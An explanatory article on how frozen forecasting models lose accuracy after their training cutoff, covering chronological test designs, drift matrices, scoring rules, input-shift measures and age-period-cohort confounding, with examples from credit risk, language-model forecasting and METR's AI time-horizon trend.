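# How forecasting models lose accuracy after their training cutoff, and what this means for forecasts of AI progress

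## What is a forecasting model frozen at a cutoff?

A forecasting model is a rule, learned from past data, for using current information to predict something nobody has observed yet, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether an economy will grow, or how well next year's AI systems will do on a test. The learning stops at a date called the training cutoff. The model is frozen if its owners keep using it after that date without retraining it on newer data. Even a regularly retrained model is frozen between updates, so one that a bank retrains every January is frozen until the following January.

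Temporal drift is the change in a frozen model's accuracy caused by changes in the world since its cutoff. The central question is how much of the model's accuracy at the cutoff remains one, two or five periods later.

### Three kinds of model

The oldest kind of forecasting model is a statistical model fitted to a table or a time series. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used data on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 to study a credit-risk model, which estimates the probability that a loan will go bad from its recorded features. They trained one version on all loans issued before 2010 and ran it, unchanged, on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. The procedure for a time series is much the same, but the inputs are earlier values of the series.

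A language model, trained on a very large body of text, can also forecast when asked for a probability. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) put 287 yes-or-no questions to such models, all posed as of 1 July 2026. One was whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The statistics office published the second-quarter estimate on 13 August. The models' forecasts draw on the text they trained on and, in some runs, on documents they look up. The models were not fitted to a table of GDP figures.

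The third example is a curve fitted to past AI results and extended forward. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, did this at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated for each model its time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Then they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

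log(horizon) = α + β × release date

The slope β corresponds to the horizon doubling every 207 days over 2019–2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. OpenAI's o3, near the end of the data, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching a working month (167 hours) would take six and a half more doublings, or about 3.7 years at that pace. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that the horizon would reach a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The trend line is a forecasting model, even though it has only two fitted numbers and includes nothing about chips, money or algorithms. Its cutoff is the release date of the last AI model in the fit.

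### Cutoff, test period and lag

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write a forecast in a form that makes "frozen" exact:

ŷ(t+h) = g(X(t), θ)

Here X(t) is the information available at time t, θ stands for the fitted parameters, and h is the forecast horizon, or how far ahead the forecast reaches. Freezing a model fixes θ, but X(t) can still change. The credit model frozen at the end of 2009 still takes the details of a loan issued in 2015 as input, and a language model whose parameters date from last year can read this morning's news with a search tool.

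The test period is the month, quarter or year whose outcomes are used to score the model, and the lag is the time between the cutoff and that period. For the frozen credit model, the lag is one year for 2010 and nine years for 2018. Lag is different from horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast reaches. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) covers GraphCast, a weather model trained on data from 1979 to 2017. A GraphCast forecast made in 2022 has a horizon of a few days and a lag of about five years. For an extended trend line, lag and horizon are equal because the line takes in no new information after its last data point.

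### Random and chronological splits

Scoring a model requires data that it did not train on. Machine learning practitioners usually shuffle all the examples and hold some back for scoring, often a fifth. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) explain in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that this practice assumes that these examples and the ones the model will be used on are all independent draws from one distribution. If that is true, the model's error on the held-back examples is an unbiased estimate of its error in use.

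They also recall an early case in which it did not hold, a handwriting competition run by NIST, the American standards institute. Census workers wrote the training digits, and high-school students wrote the official test digits. Systems with under 1% error on held-back Census digits did substantially worse on the students' digits. Yann LeCun later mixed digits from both groups into the training and test sets, which made the two sets alike. That fix isn't available for a model in use over time, because nobody can add next year's data to this year's training set.

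A chronological split respects that limit by using one period for training and a later, non-overlapping period for testing. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a paper on automated comment moderation, calls this a "time-stratified" split.

A made-up example shows how shuffling hides drift. Suppose 10% of loans go bad in each year from 2010 to 2013 and 30% in each year from 2014 to 2017, with the same number of loans every year. We shuffle the loans from all eight years and hold back a fifth for testing. If the model's inputs include the year, it learns both rates and does well on the held-back loans. Without the year, it predicts 20% for every loan, and about 20% of the held-back loans do go bad. Neither test reveals the drift, but if we train on 2010–2013 and test on 2014–2017, the model predicts 10% when the true figure is 30%.

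Real data show a similar but less clear-cut pattern. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares six models of a Canadian coast guard ship's fuel use under random and chronological splits, both with 80% of the records used for training. Switching from the random split to the chronological one reversed the ranking of the two model families. Under the random split, every model's test score was also close to its training score, which many practitioners would take as a sign that the models were sound. A random split puts records from around the same time as almost every test record into the training set, so it measures how well a model fills gaps in conditions its training data already cover.

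Drift explains only part of the difference between the two scores. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) tests models that predict how soon programmers will remove lines of code, and scores them by the share of pairs of lines they rank correctly. The score was 0.83 when the researchers split lines by file and 0.72 when they tested forward in time. It was about 0.75 when they kept all the lines added by one commit (a single saved change) on the same side of the split. Most of the inflation therefore came from having lines from the same commit on both sides of the split, and little came from the passage of time.

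The gap also varies. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of ad-click prediction, finds that the random split overstates performance on the nearest test day by about 0.014 on a ranking score. Across the four test days after that cutoff, the difference ranged from −0.004 to +0.016. At a second cutoff, it was close to zero on the nearest day.

A clean comparison therefore changes only the dates of the training text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of language models of the same design on equal amounts of text. In each pair, one model's text stopped in September 2017, while the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019. They then evaluated both models on the same test documents from 2018 and 2019.

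Hewamalage and colleagues accept shuffling for some models of stationary series, meaning series whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, but this assumes there is no drift. For a process that does change, *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) says the gap between the training and test data should match the time the model will have to run without an update. A model that its owners will replace every two years therefore needs to be tested on data from two years after its training data ends, and a test on the next month's data is not enough.

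### Four ways to run the test

A chronological test can take several forms, which measure different things. The table shows four of them applied to yearly data from 2007 to 2018, like the loan records above.

| Protocol | Training data | Test data | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed cutoff | 2007–2009 | Each year from 2010 to 2018 | How did this one model age? |
| Successive cutoffs | Data up to 2009, then up to 2010, and so on | Every year after each cutoff | How much accuracy goes at a given lag, whatever the starting year? |
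| Expanding window | 2007–2009, then 2007–2010, and so on | The next year only | How good is a model retrained every year on all past data? |
| Rolling window | 2007–2009, then 2008–2010, and so on | The next year only | How good is a model retrained every year on recent data alone? |

**One fixed cutoff** takes the least work, and when the cutoff is in the past, it is the simplest form of backtest. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses it for most of its comparisons. For instance, it trains models on American yearbook portraits from before 1970, tests them on later ones, and reports both the average score and the worst period's score. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does the same with METR's time horizons, fitting the trend to earlier AI models only and comparing it with later models.

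A single cutoff tests a model against only one history. In the study of code lines, the forward score for removals ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 over five cutoffs, depending on which projects were deleting code at the time. A single cutoff also tests each year at only one lag. If the credit model does badly in 2014, its fifth year of service, we can't tell whether the cause is the model's age or conditions that year.

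Training models at **successive cutoffs** removes this link, because models of several ages are all tested on 2014. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) trains a model at each cutoff on all the data up to that date and scores it on every period. The resulting table of scores is called a drift matrix and is covered in the next section. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) instead trains each model on a single period, with the same number of examples each time. Otherwise, later models would have both more data and newer data, and it would be unclear which helped. Cumulative training is closer to what companies do, but it makes the effect of newer data harder to isolate.

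Agarwal and Nenkova also warn against a similar-looking design, in which models are trained on different periods but all tested on the same year. This design shows whether newer training data help for that year, but it can't show whether a model gets worse over time, because each model is tested on only one year. The chosen year may also be unusual. For example, Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from 2018 are longer and mention more people and places than those from earlier years.

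**Expanding and rolling windows** test a model that someone keeps retraining. In *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026), the first training window is [0, w] and each step moves forward by s, so the second window is [0, w+s] if it expands and [s, w+s] if it rolls. *A dynamical model of the U.S. mathematics graduate degree pipeline* (2026) uses expanding windows to refit its model on data up to 1990, 1995 and so on to 2015, each time predicting only the following year's degrees. Rahman and Tabassum's rolling version of the credit model trains on the latest three years.

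When every test falls in the next year, the lag never exceeds one year, so a good score doesn't show how well the same model would do after five years without retraining. The difference in score between the frozen model and the retrained one in, say, 2016 shows how much retraining would have helped that year. Comparing the two windows with each other shows whether old data still help. Thomas and colleagues set up that comparison for language models, training some on all the web text up to a cutoff and others on only the last five years of it, then testing both on the next year's text.

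### The scores

Suppose a model gives four yes-or-no questions probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the answers turn out to be yes, no, yes and no.

**Accuracy** is the share of forecasts that are correct. When forecasts are given as probabilities, the most probable outcome counts as the forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for language-model forecasters, uses this rule. The model's four forecasts here count as yes, yes, no and no. Two are correct, so accuracy is 50%.

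The **Brier score** keeps the probabilities. It is the mean squared distance between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

In the example, the score is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.19. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that the score is popular because it is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe.

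A low Brier score can reflect little forecasting skill. If only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09 without reading the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with a forecast that uses only the base rate. Two variants of the score are also easy to misread. Wang and colleagues convert it to an index, 100 × (1 − √BS), on which higher is better and a constant 50% forecast gets 50. *Forecast-Dojo* adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so an even split between two outcomes scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

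The **area under the ROC curve**, or AUC, measures only how well a model ranks events. If every event that happened is paired with every event that did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the event that happened. The example has four such pairs, and the model ranks three correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. In the fourth, it gave 0.4 to the event that happened and 0.6 to the one that did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Yao and colleagues use AUC for predicting deaths in hospital, where one outcome is much more common than the other. If 5% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 95% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

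Whether drift shows up can depend on the choice of score. Suppose that a few years later the model gives half its former probabilities (0.45, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to four similar questions with the same answers. The AUC is still 0.75, because the order is the same, and accuracy is still 50%. But the Brier score has risen from 0.19 to 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would get by answering 50% every time.

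For forecasts of a quantity, the **mean absolute error** is the average size of the miss. Suppose a curve predicts benchmark scores of 48, 56 and 64 for the next three years and the actual scores are 46, 50 and 60. The misses are 2, 6 and 4, so the mean absolute error is 4 points. Whether that is good depends on how large the error of an alternative forecast would be. The simplest alternative is persistence, which repeats the latest known value. If the last score before the cutoff was 42, persistence misses by 4, 8 and 18, an average of 10, so the curve is more accurate. For quantities that grow by doubling, analysts usually measure the error in the logarithm, so that an error of a factor of two counts the same at ten minutes as at ten hours.

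**Coverage** tests a forecast's stated uncertainty by measuring how often outcomes fall within the stated range. If a forecaster gives ten 80% intervals and six contain the later value, coverage is 60%, and the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place. For a quantile, coverage is the share of outcomes at or below it. If a curve is meant to mark the 95th percentile, about 38 of 40 later AI models should fall at or below it. If only 32 do, its coverage is 80%. Extremely wide intervals cover every outcome, so coverage should be judged together with width.

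*The Customer Is the Builder* refits the trend to 10,000 resamples of the AI models to get a 5th-to-95th-percentile band for where the trend line might lie. Individual AI models scatter around any trend line, so more than one in ten of them can fall outside such a band even if the trend has not changed.

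## How is the loss of accuracy after the cutoff measured?

A drift matrix contains the scores of models with successive training cutoffs on every test period. Researchers reduce it to a curve or a single number in several ways, which can produce different results for the same model.

### The drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti write each entry of the matrix as M(i, j), the score that a model trained on all data through period i gets on period j. Here is an invented example, with accuracy in per cent:

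| Trained through | Tested on 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80 | 77 | 70 | 69 |
| 2023 | – | 80 | 73 | 72 |
| 2024 | – | – | 76 | 75 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 78 |

Each row follows one frozen model through time. Each column compares models of different ages on the same test.

The diagonal (80, 80, 76, 78) shows each model's score on the last period it trained on, using test examples held out of training. Holzinger and Colletti hold out 30% of each period. The 2023 model was trained on other examples from 2023, so its diagonal score is not a forecast and has the same advantage that a random split gives. The drop from the diagonal to the next cell therefore reflects both drift and the loss of that advantage. Agarwal and Nenkova leave the diagonal out of their matrices because one of their datasets has only 2,000 tweets a year, too few to set any aside for a same-year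 test. They first score each model on the following period.

Cells to the right of the diagonal are forward tests, in which the model's training data includes nothing from the test period. Cells to the left, which are blank here, test a model on periods before its cutoff. Holzinger and Colletti use these tests to check that a model retrained on all the data so far is still accurate on the older periods, but the tests don't help us judge a forecast.

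If each model trains on only one period, the left-hand cells can be low too. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to tell whether a Republican or a Democratic politician wrote a tweet. The classifier trained on tweets from 2020 had an F1 score of 78.0 out of 100 on tweets from 2020 and 45.8 on tweets from 2015. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items given a label that were labeled correctly) and recall (the share of items belonging under that label that were given it).

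Holzinger and Colletti's simplest summary of the matrix is "decay", the average of the diagonal minus the average of all the forward cells. In the example, the diagonal averages 78.5 and the six forward cells average 72.7, so decay is 5.8 points.

The measured decay depends on how many periods the study covers. With T periods, the average lag of the forward cells is (T + 1)/3, which is 1.7 years for our four years. Holzinger and Colletti's matrix for classifying yearbook portraits as male or female has 104 yearly periods, so its average lag is 35 years. A decay of 5.8 points would therefore mean a much faster loss of accuracy per year in our matrix than in theirs.

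Decay also averages over cutoffs whose results may differ widely. With training data ending in 1944, convolutional networks, a standard kind of image classifier, did 16.7 points worse on later portraits than on same-year ones. With a 1978 cutoff, they did 5.3 points better on the later portraits.

### The lag curve

The lag curve shows how accuracy changes with a model's age. It averages all the cells that have the same lag ℓ:

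F(ℓ) = mean over i of M(i, i + ℓ)

In the example this means averaging along diagonals:

- F(0) = (80 + 80 + 76 + 78) / 4 = 78.5
- F(1) = (77 + 73 + 75) / 3 = 75
- F(2) = (70 + 72) / 2 = 71
- F(3) = 69

The average model loses 3.5 points in its first year, 4 in its second and 2 in its third. Holzinger and Colletti say that this separates the effect of time since the cutoff from the difficulty of any single period, but it does so only partly, because the points on the curve average over different test years. F(1) uses tests from 2023, 2024 and 2025, while F(3) uses only the 2025 test. If the 2025 test happened to be easy, the right-hand end of the curve would be too high.

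One remedy is to keep only the test years for which every lag is available. Here that leaves only 2025, where the scores are 78, 75, 72 and 69, so they fall by 3 points with each additional year of lag. This method leaves six of the ten scores unused.

The curve also averages out differences between cutoffs. The three models with data for the first year after their cutoff lost 3, 7 and 1 points in that year. Someone who plans to use a single model for one year might care more about the 7-point loss than the average.

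### A falling score and a widening gap

The 2022 model's score fell 11 points in three years, from 80 to 69. But a model trained on 2025 data scores only 78 on the 2025 test, so the older model is 9 points behind it, or 3 points for each year of age.

Thomas and colleagues use this second comparison. Let L(s, t) be the loss (the error, so lower is better) in year t of a model trained on year s. The excess loss is

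ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

For accuracy, where higher is better, we reverse the sign and take M(j, j) − M(i, j). The 2022 model's gap is then 0, 3, 6 and 9 points over the four years, although its raw score fell by 3, then 7, then 1. The 2023 and 2024 models also fall behind by exactly 3 points a year, which is hard to see in the raw scores.

The two figures for the 2022 model are linked by a simple identity:

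M(i, i) − M(i, j) = [M(j, j) − M(i, j)] + [M(i, i) − M(j, j)]

With the numbers filled in, 11 = 9 + 2. The last bracket compares two models that are each up to date for their own test. The 2-point difference may come from a harder test in 2025, but that would need separate evidence.

In real data the two figures can be far apart. Luu and colleagues' party classifier trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a fall of 43.0 points. The classifier trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on the 2020 test, so the older one was 29.6 points behind. Another of their tasks was to pick which of 15 angles a news article takes on an issue. A model trained on articles from 2009–2010 scored 27.0 on that period and 26.0 on 2015–2016. Its score fell by only 1.0 point, but it was 7.4 points behind a model trained on 2015–2016 articles, which scored 33.4 on the later test.

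Excess loss has limitations too. It doesn't show whether the old model is still good enough to use, because a model can fall behind a newer one while its own score rises. It also compares the old model with one that nobody could have had when the forecasts were made. At the start of 2025, the newest possible model was trained through 2024, and it went on to score 75. Retraining every year would therefore have recovered only 6 of the 9 points.

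A third problem, already noted for cumulative training, is that the newer model is also trained on more data. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by training models of the same size, each on a single year's text, with the same training budget.

### What a single late test year can show

Agarwal and Nenkova use "temporal deterioration" for the change along a row, which is the change in one fixed model's score over successive test periods. They use "temporal adaptation" for the improvement down a column, which is the improvement on one test period that comes from training on more recent data.

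The last column of our example (69, 72, 75 and 78) illustrates their warning, described earlier, about testing every model on the same year. The column shows that each year of fresher data added 3 points to a model's score in 2025, but not whether any model lost accuracy over time. If the 2022 model had scored 60 in 2022, it would have improved by 9 points by 2025, and the column would be the same.

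Something close to this happened in one of Agarwal and Nenkova's own experiments. They trained models to find the names of people, places and organisations in tweets, starting from RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of text. These are the F1 scores they report:

| Trained on | Tested on 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
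| 2015 | – | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| 2016 | – | – | 70.3 | 69.3 | 78.9 |
| 2017 | – | – | – | 68.6 | 78.3 |
| 2018 | – | – | – | – | 80.0 |

The model trained on 2014 data did about 10 points better on 2019 tweets than on 2015 tweets. It still did 2.2 points worse on the 2019 tweets than the model trained on 2018 data. Someone who tested only on 2019 tweets could easily have presented that gap as five years of decay.

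Luu and colleagues nevertheless hold the test period fixed so that differences in difficulty between tests don't affect the result. The better design depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to retrain needs the column, which compares models on the same test period and so shows what newer data would add. Someone relying on a forecast published three years ago, and on its stated accuracy, needs the row, which follows one model across several test periods.

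### Fitting a slope

To compare eight tasks, Luu and colleagues reduce each one to a temporal degradation score, the average rate at which performance worsens as the training and test periods move apart. Write S(t′→t) for the score in period t of a model trained on period t′. They first compute

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

Then, for each test period t, they fit a straight line to D as a function of the training period t′. The slope is the degradation score for that test period, and the final score is the average of these scores over test periods.

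For the 2025 test in our example, the values of D for the four models are −9, −6, −3 and 0, which lie on a line with a slope of 3. The 2024 and 2023 tests also give slopes of 3, so the degradation score is 3 points a year. (Only one model has a score for 2022, so that test gives no slope.)

The score includes a sign term because Luu and colleagues test models trained after the test period as well as before it. Suppose models trained two years and one year before the test lose 6 and 3 points, and models trained one and two years after it lose 3 and 6. Plotted by training year, with 0 for the test year itself, the losses are 6, 3, 0, 3, 6, and the best straight line through them is flat. Reversing the sign on one side gives −6, −3, 0, 3, 6, which has a slope of 3. But the score then combines the loss from training before the test period with the loss from training after it, and forecasters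 face only the first.

Luu and colleagues' scores run from 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review to 7.72 for predicting a politician's party. A straight line fits the party data very well (correlation 0.98) and the review data poorly (0.30). The difference between these two tasks' scores is clear, but finer comparisons are risky because the length of a period differs between tasks. The study uses single years for tweets, two-year periods for news, and periods of between five and twenty years for one set of scientific abstracts. Luu and colleagues warn that the choice of periods affects the scores.

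The formula in their appendix also takes the absolute value of each slope before averaging. A test period in which older training data happened to give better results then raises the score instead of lowering it, so random variation alone produces a score above zero.

A slope also doesn't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly. If the gaps at lags of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years were 0, 9, 9 and 9 instead of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the fitted slope would be 2.7, close to the original 3. But with the sudden drop, a one-year-old model is already as far behind as a three-year-old one, and retraining every year would gain nothing.

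### Averaging over a model's working life

People who detect malicious software face opponents who keep changing their methods, so they often care about a detector's performance over its whole period of use. *TESSERACT* (2018), a paper on detecting malicious Android apps, introduced the area under time, or AUT, for this purpose. If f(x₁), …, f(x_N) are a model's scores in N successive test periods, then

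AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

AUT is the area under the line that joins the scores, divided by the length of time the line covers. The 2022 model's three forward scores in our example are 77, 70 and 69, so its AUT is (73.5 + 69.5) / 2 = 71.5. The plain average is 72. AUT is lower here because it gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others.

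AUT measures average performance, not the rate of loss. A model that scored 71.5 in all three years would have the same AUT as the one that fell from 77 to 69, and so would one that rose from 69 to 77.

The measure can also hide which of two models is better at a particular age. In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) trained two detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month from 2015 to 2018. Over the full 48 months, their AUTs based on F1 were 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin. The yearly figures vary more:

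| Detector | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

DeepDrebin did better in the second year but worse in the other three. Kan and colleagues therefore recommend also computing AUT over shorter windows. A company that replaces its detector every year, for example, doesn't need the four-year figure.

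Both versions of *TESSERACT* advise plotting each period's score separately instead of pooling all the results since the cutoff. Pooling smooths the curve but makes it slower to show a decline. With equal numbers of test examples each year, the pooled accuracies for our 2022 model are 77, 73.5 and 72, so the pooled figure for 2025 is 3 points higher than the model's accuracy on that year's examples.

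The measured loss also depends on which score is averaged. A detector's F1 changes with the share of malware in the test data, even if its accuracy on each kind of app stays the same. When the original *TESSERACT* experiments raised that share from 10% to 90% by removing harmless apps, one detector's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.94, although neither the detector nor the malware had changed. Kan and colleagues keep the share between 8% and 12% in every month, so that changes in the mix of apps aren't mistaken for changes in the detector's performance.

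### Measures that need no outcomes

All the measures described so far need outcomes, which can take years to arrive. A lender knows the income of this month's applicants but won't know for some time which of them will repay. A common shortcut is to compare the new inputs with the training inputs and treat a large difference as a warning that accuracy may have fallen.

The **population stability index**, or PSI, does this for one input at a time. We divide the input's range into bins and compare the share of cases in each bin at training time, p_b, with the later share, q_b:

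PSI = Σ (q_b − p_b) × ln(q_b / p_b), summed over the bins

The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. Here is a made-up lender with three income bands:

| Income band | Share of applicants at the cutoff | Share later | Default rate at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| High | 20% | 40% | 5% |

The low band contributes (−0.2) × ln(0.6) = 0.10, the middle band nothing, and the high band 0.2 × ln(2) = 0.14. The PSI is the sum, 0.24.

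The **maximum mean discrepancy**, or MMD, compares many inputs at once. It starts from a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two cases are. If x and x′ are cases from the training period and y and y′ are cases from the later one, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the two periods have the same distribution, cases from different periods are on average as similar as cases from the same period, and MMD is zero. MMD can detect changes that a bin-by-bin comparison of single inputs misses. For example, the shares of young applicants and of rich applicants might both stay the same while the rich applicants change from mostly old to mostly young.

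The similarity function determines what MMD can detect. With a plain dot product, MMD reduces to the distance between the averages of the two samples. Thomas and colleagues turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then use that distance to compare web text from different years. The average moved further from its 2013 position almost every year. But this distance would not detect a change in the spread of the documents that left the average in place.

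Luu and colleagues use an even simpler measure for text. They list the 10,000 most frequent words from each of two periods and count how many words appear on both lists.

#### Why inputs and accuracy can part ways

Holzinger and Colletti distinguish three kinds of change: in the distribution of a model's inputs, P(X), in how common each outcome is, P(Y), and in the chance of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X). PSI and MMD measure only the change in inputs.

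If the lender's model has learned the three default rates in the table and these rates stay the same, the change in applicants does no harm, and a PSI of 0.24 is a false alarm. The model's expected overall default rate falls from 14% to 11%, and so does the true rate. Its Brier score improves from 0.117 to 0.094, because more applicants now come from the band whose outcomes are easiest to predict.

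Suppose instead that the mix of applicants stays the same but a recession doubles the default rate in every band. The PSI is zero, but the model still predicts 14% defaults when the true rate is 28%.

A shift in the inputs does become harmful if it moves cases into a region where the model had little training data and learned the relation badly. A lender that had never served high earners could only guess about them, and those guesses would matter once high earners made up 40% of applicants.

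In Luu and colleagues' results, the link between inputs and accuracy varied widely by task. Across pairs of training and test periods, the correlation between shared vocabulary and the model's score was 0.84 for predicting politicians' parties, 0.51 for sorting names in tweets into people, places and organisations, and 0.14 for predicting restaurant ratings. Agarwal and Nenkova cite work by Röttger and Pierrehumbert in which large changes in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word, accompanied small changes in performance on a classification task.

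An input measure can also reflect a change in data collection. Thomas and colleagues found that their web text changed most sharply in 2017, when the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in two others. That year, Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied all three, had widened the set of pages it gathers. Much of the shift in the data didn't come from any change in how people write.

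An alarm based on inputs is therefore mainly useful for deciding when to check outcomes early. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works, especially where the relation between inputs and outcomes can change without warning.

### How much a few periods can prove

Suppose each cell of our invented matrix comes from 10,000 questions. The standard error of each accuracy is then under half a point, so the 2022 model's fall from 80 to 69 is too large to be luck in the choice of questions. But that precision applies only to the years 2022–2025. We have only three yearly changes (−3, −7 and −1) from which to estimate how much accuracy a similar model would lose over another three years, and asking more questions per year would not give us more.

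A cell can also be imprecise because it is based on few test examples. In the yearbook matrix, all 21 models trained on 1905 portraits have a same-year accuracy that is a multiple of 10%, as we would expect if they were tested on ten portraits. One more correct answer on that test would change the row's decay by 10 points.

Extra rows add less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because all the models in a column are scored on the same test. Agarwal and Nenkova's name-finding results contain ten changes from one test year to the next. The average change is +3.5 points, but it is positive only because of the four changes from 2018 to 2019, which all lie between 9.6 and 10.0. Those four are close to a single observation, that the 2019 tweets suited every model. The other six changes average −0.7 points, so the overall average is weak evidence that these models improve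 with age.

Agarwal and Nenkova use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the typical change differs from zero. The test ranks the changes by size and compares the positive ones with the negative ones. They find no significant change in this case. They note that their test does not account for variation between repeated training runs of the same model. Another weakness is that it treats the ten changes as independent.

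Bootstrapping by period is one way to account for the shared years. An ordinary bootstrap randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the observations, with replacement, recomputes the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of these averages shows how uncertain the original average is. Bootstrapping by period works the same way but draws whole periods instead of individual observations, keeping all the models' results for each period together.

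The difference is large for the tweet data. If we draw ten changes one at a time, the chance that none of them comes from the 2018 to 2019 jump is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Nearly every resample includes the jump, so the improvement looks secure. If we instead draw four year-to-year steps, each with all its models, the chance of missing the jump is 0.75⁴, or 32%. The interval is much wider, as it should be when the result depends on one year.

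Bootstrapping by period still assumes that the periods are independent, but successive changes in accuracy are not. For example, an unusually hard 2024 test would produce a large fall from 2023 to 2024 and then a recovery. With a long series, we can preserve such patterns by resampling runs of several neighbouring periods, but three or four periods contain too few runs for this.

The method also can't produce a yearly drop larger than the largest in the data. The 2022 model's three yearly changes give 27 equally likely resamples, and the 95% interval for the average yearly change runs from −7 to −1 points, the full range we observed. A 15-point drop in one year lies outside that interval only because none has happened yet.

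## How can drift be told from harder questions and leaked answers?

A frozen model's score can fall for reasons other than temporal drift. The later questions may be harder, or the earlier scores may be too high because the model had already seen the answers. If a newer model scores higher on the same questions, that may be because it is better built rather than because its training data is more recent.

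### Age, test period and generation

Here is the invented drift matrix from the preceding section again:

| Trained through | Tested on 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80 | 77 | 70 | 69 |
| 2023 | – | 80 | 73 | 72 |
| 2024 | – | – | 76 | 75 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 78 |

The simplest explanation of these numbers is that a model loses 3 points for each year of lag, and that all four generations are equally good when new. Under this explanation, the questions vary slightly in difficulty, so an up-to-date model scores 80, 80, 76 and 78.

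A second account fits the table equally well. In this account, models lose only 1 point a year, each generation is 2 points better than the one before, and the questions get 2 points harder each year on top of the variation just mentioned. A 2022 model that lost no accuracy with age would score 80, 78, 72 and 72 from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting 0, 1, 2 and 3 points for age gives 80, 77, 70 and 69, which is the first row of the table. The 2024 model is 4 points better than the 2022 model and is one year old in 2025, so it scores 72 + 4 − 1 = 75. The other cells match too.

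This works because the lag is the test year minus the cutoff year. If i is the cutoff and j is the test year, then

3 × (j − i) = 1 × (j − i) + 2 × j − 2 × i

We can therefore swap 2 points of yearly drift for 2 points of harder questions and 2 points of better models without changing any score. We could also swap all 3 points and be left with no drift. Adding more models or more test years doesn't help, because the same equation holds for those too.

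Demographers have this problem when they try to separate the effects of a person's age, the calendar year (the period) and the year of birth (the cohort). *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well. But the problem affects only straight-line trends, and *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) points out that departures from a straight line are easy to separate. Under both accounts of our table, difficulty rose by 4 points more from 2023 to 2024 than it had the year before. Both would also show the same sudden drop just after each model's cutoff, the kind that leaked answers produce.

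### What breaks the tie

Each difference in the table is the sum of two trends. Along the first row, the 2022 model's loss of 11 points is three years of drift plus the change in difficulty, which could be 9 + 2 or 3 + 8. Down the last column, the 3 points between successive models are one year of drift plus one generation of progress, which could be 3 + 0 or 1 + 2. If we know any one of the three trends from another source, we can calculate the other two.

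Demographers often add an assumption. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) warns that the assumption should be based on theory because it changes the estimates. People who test forecasting models can often take an extra measurement instead.

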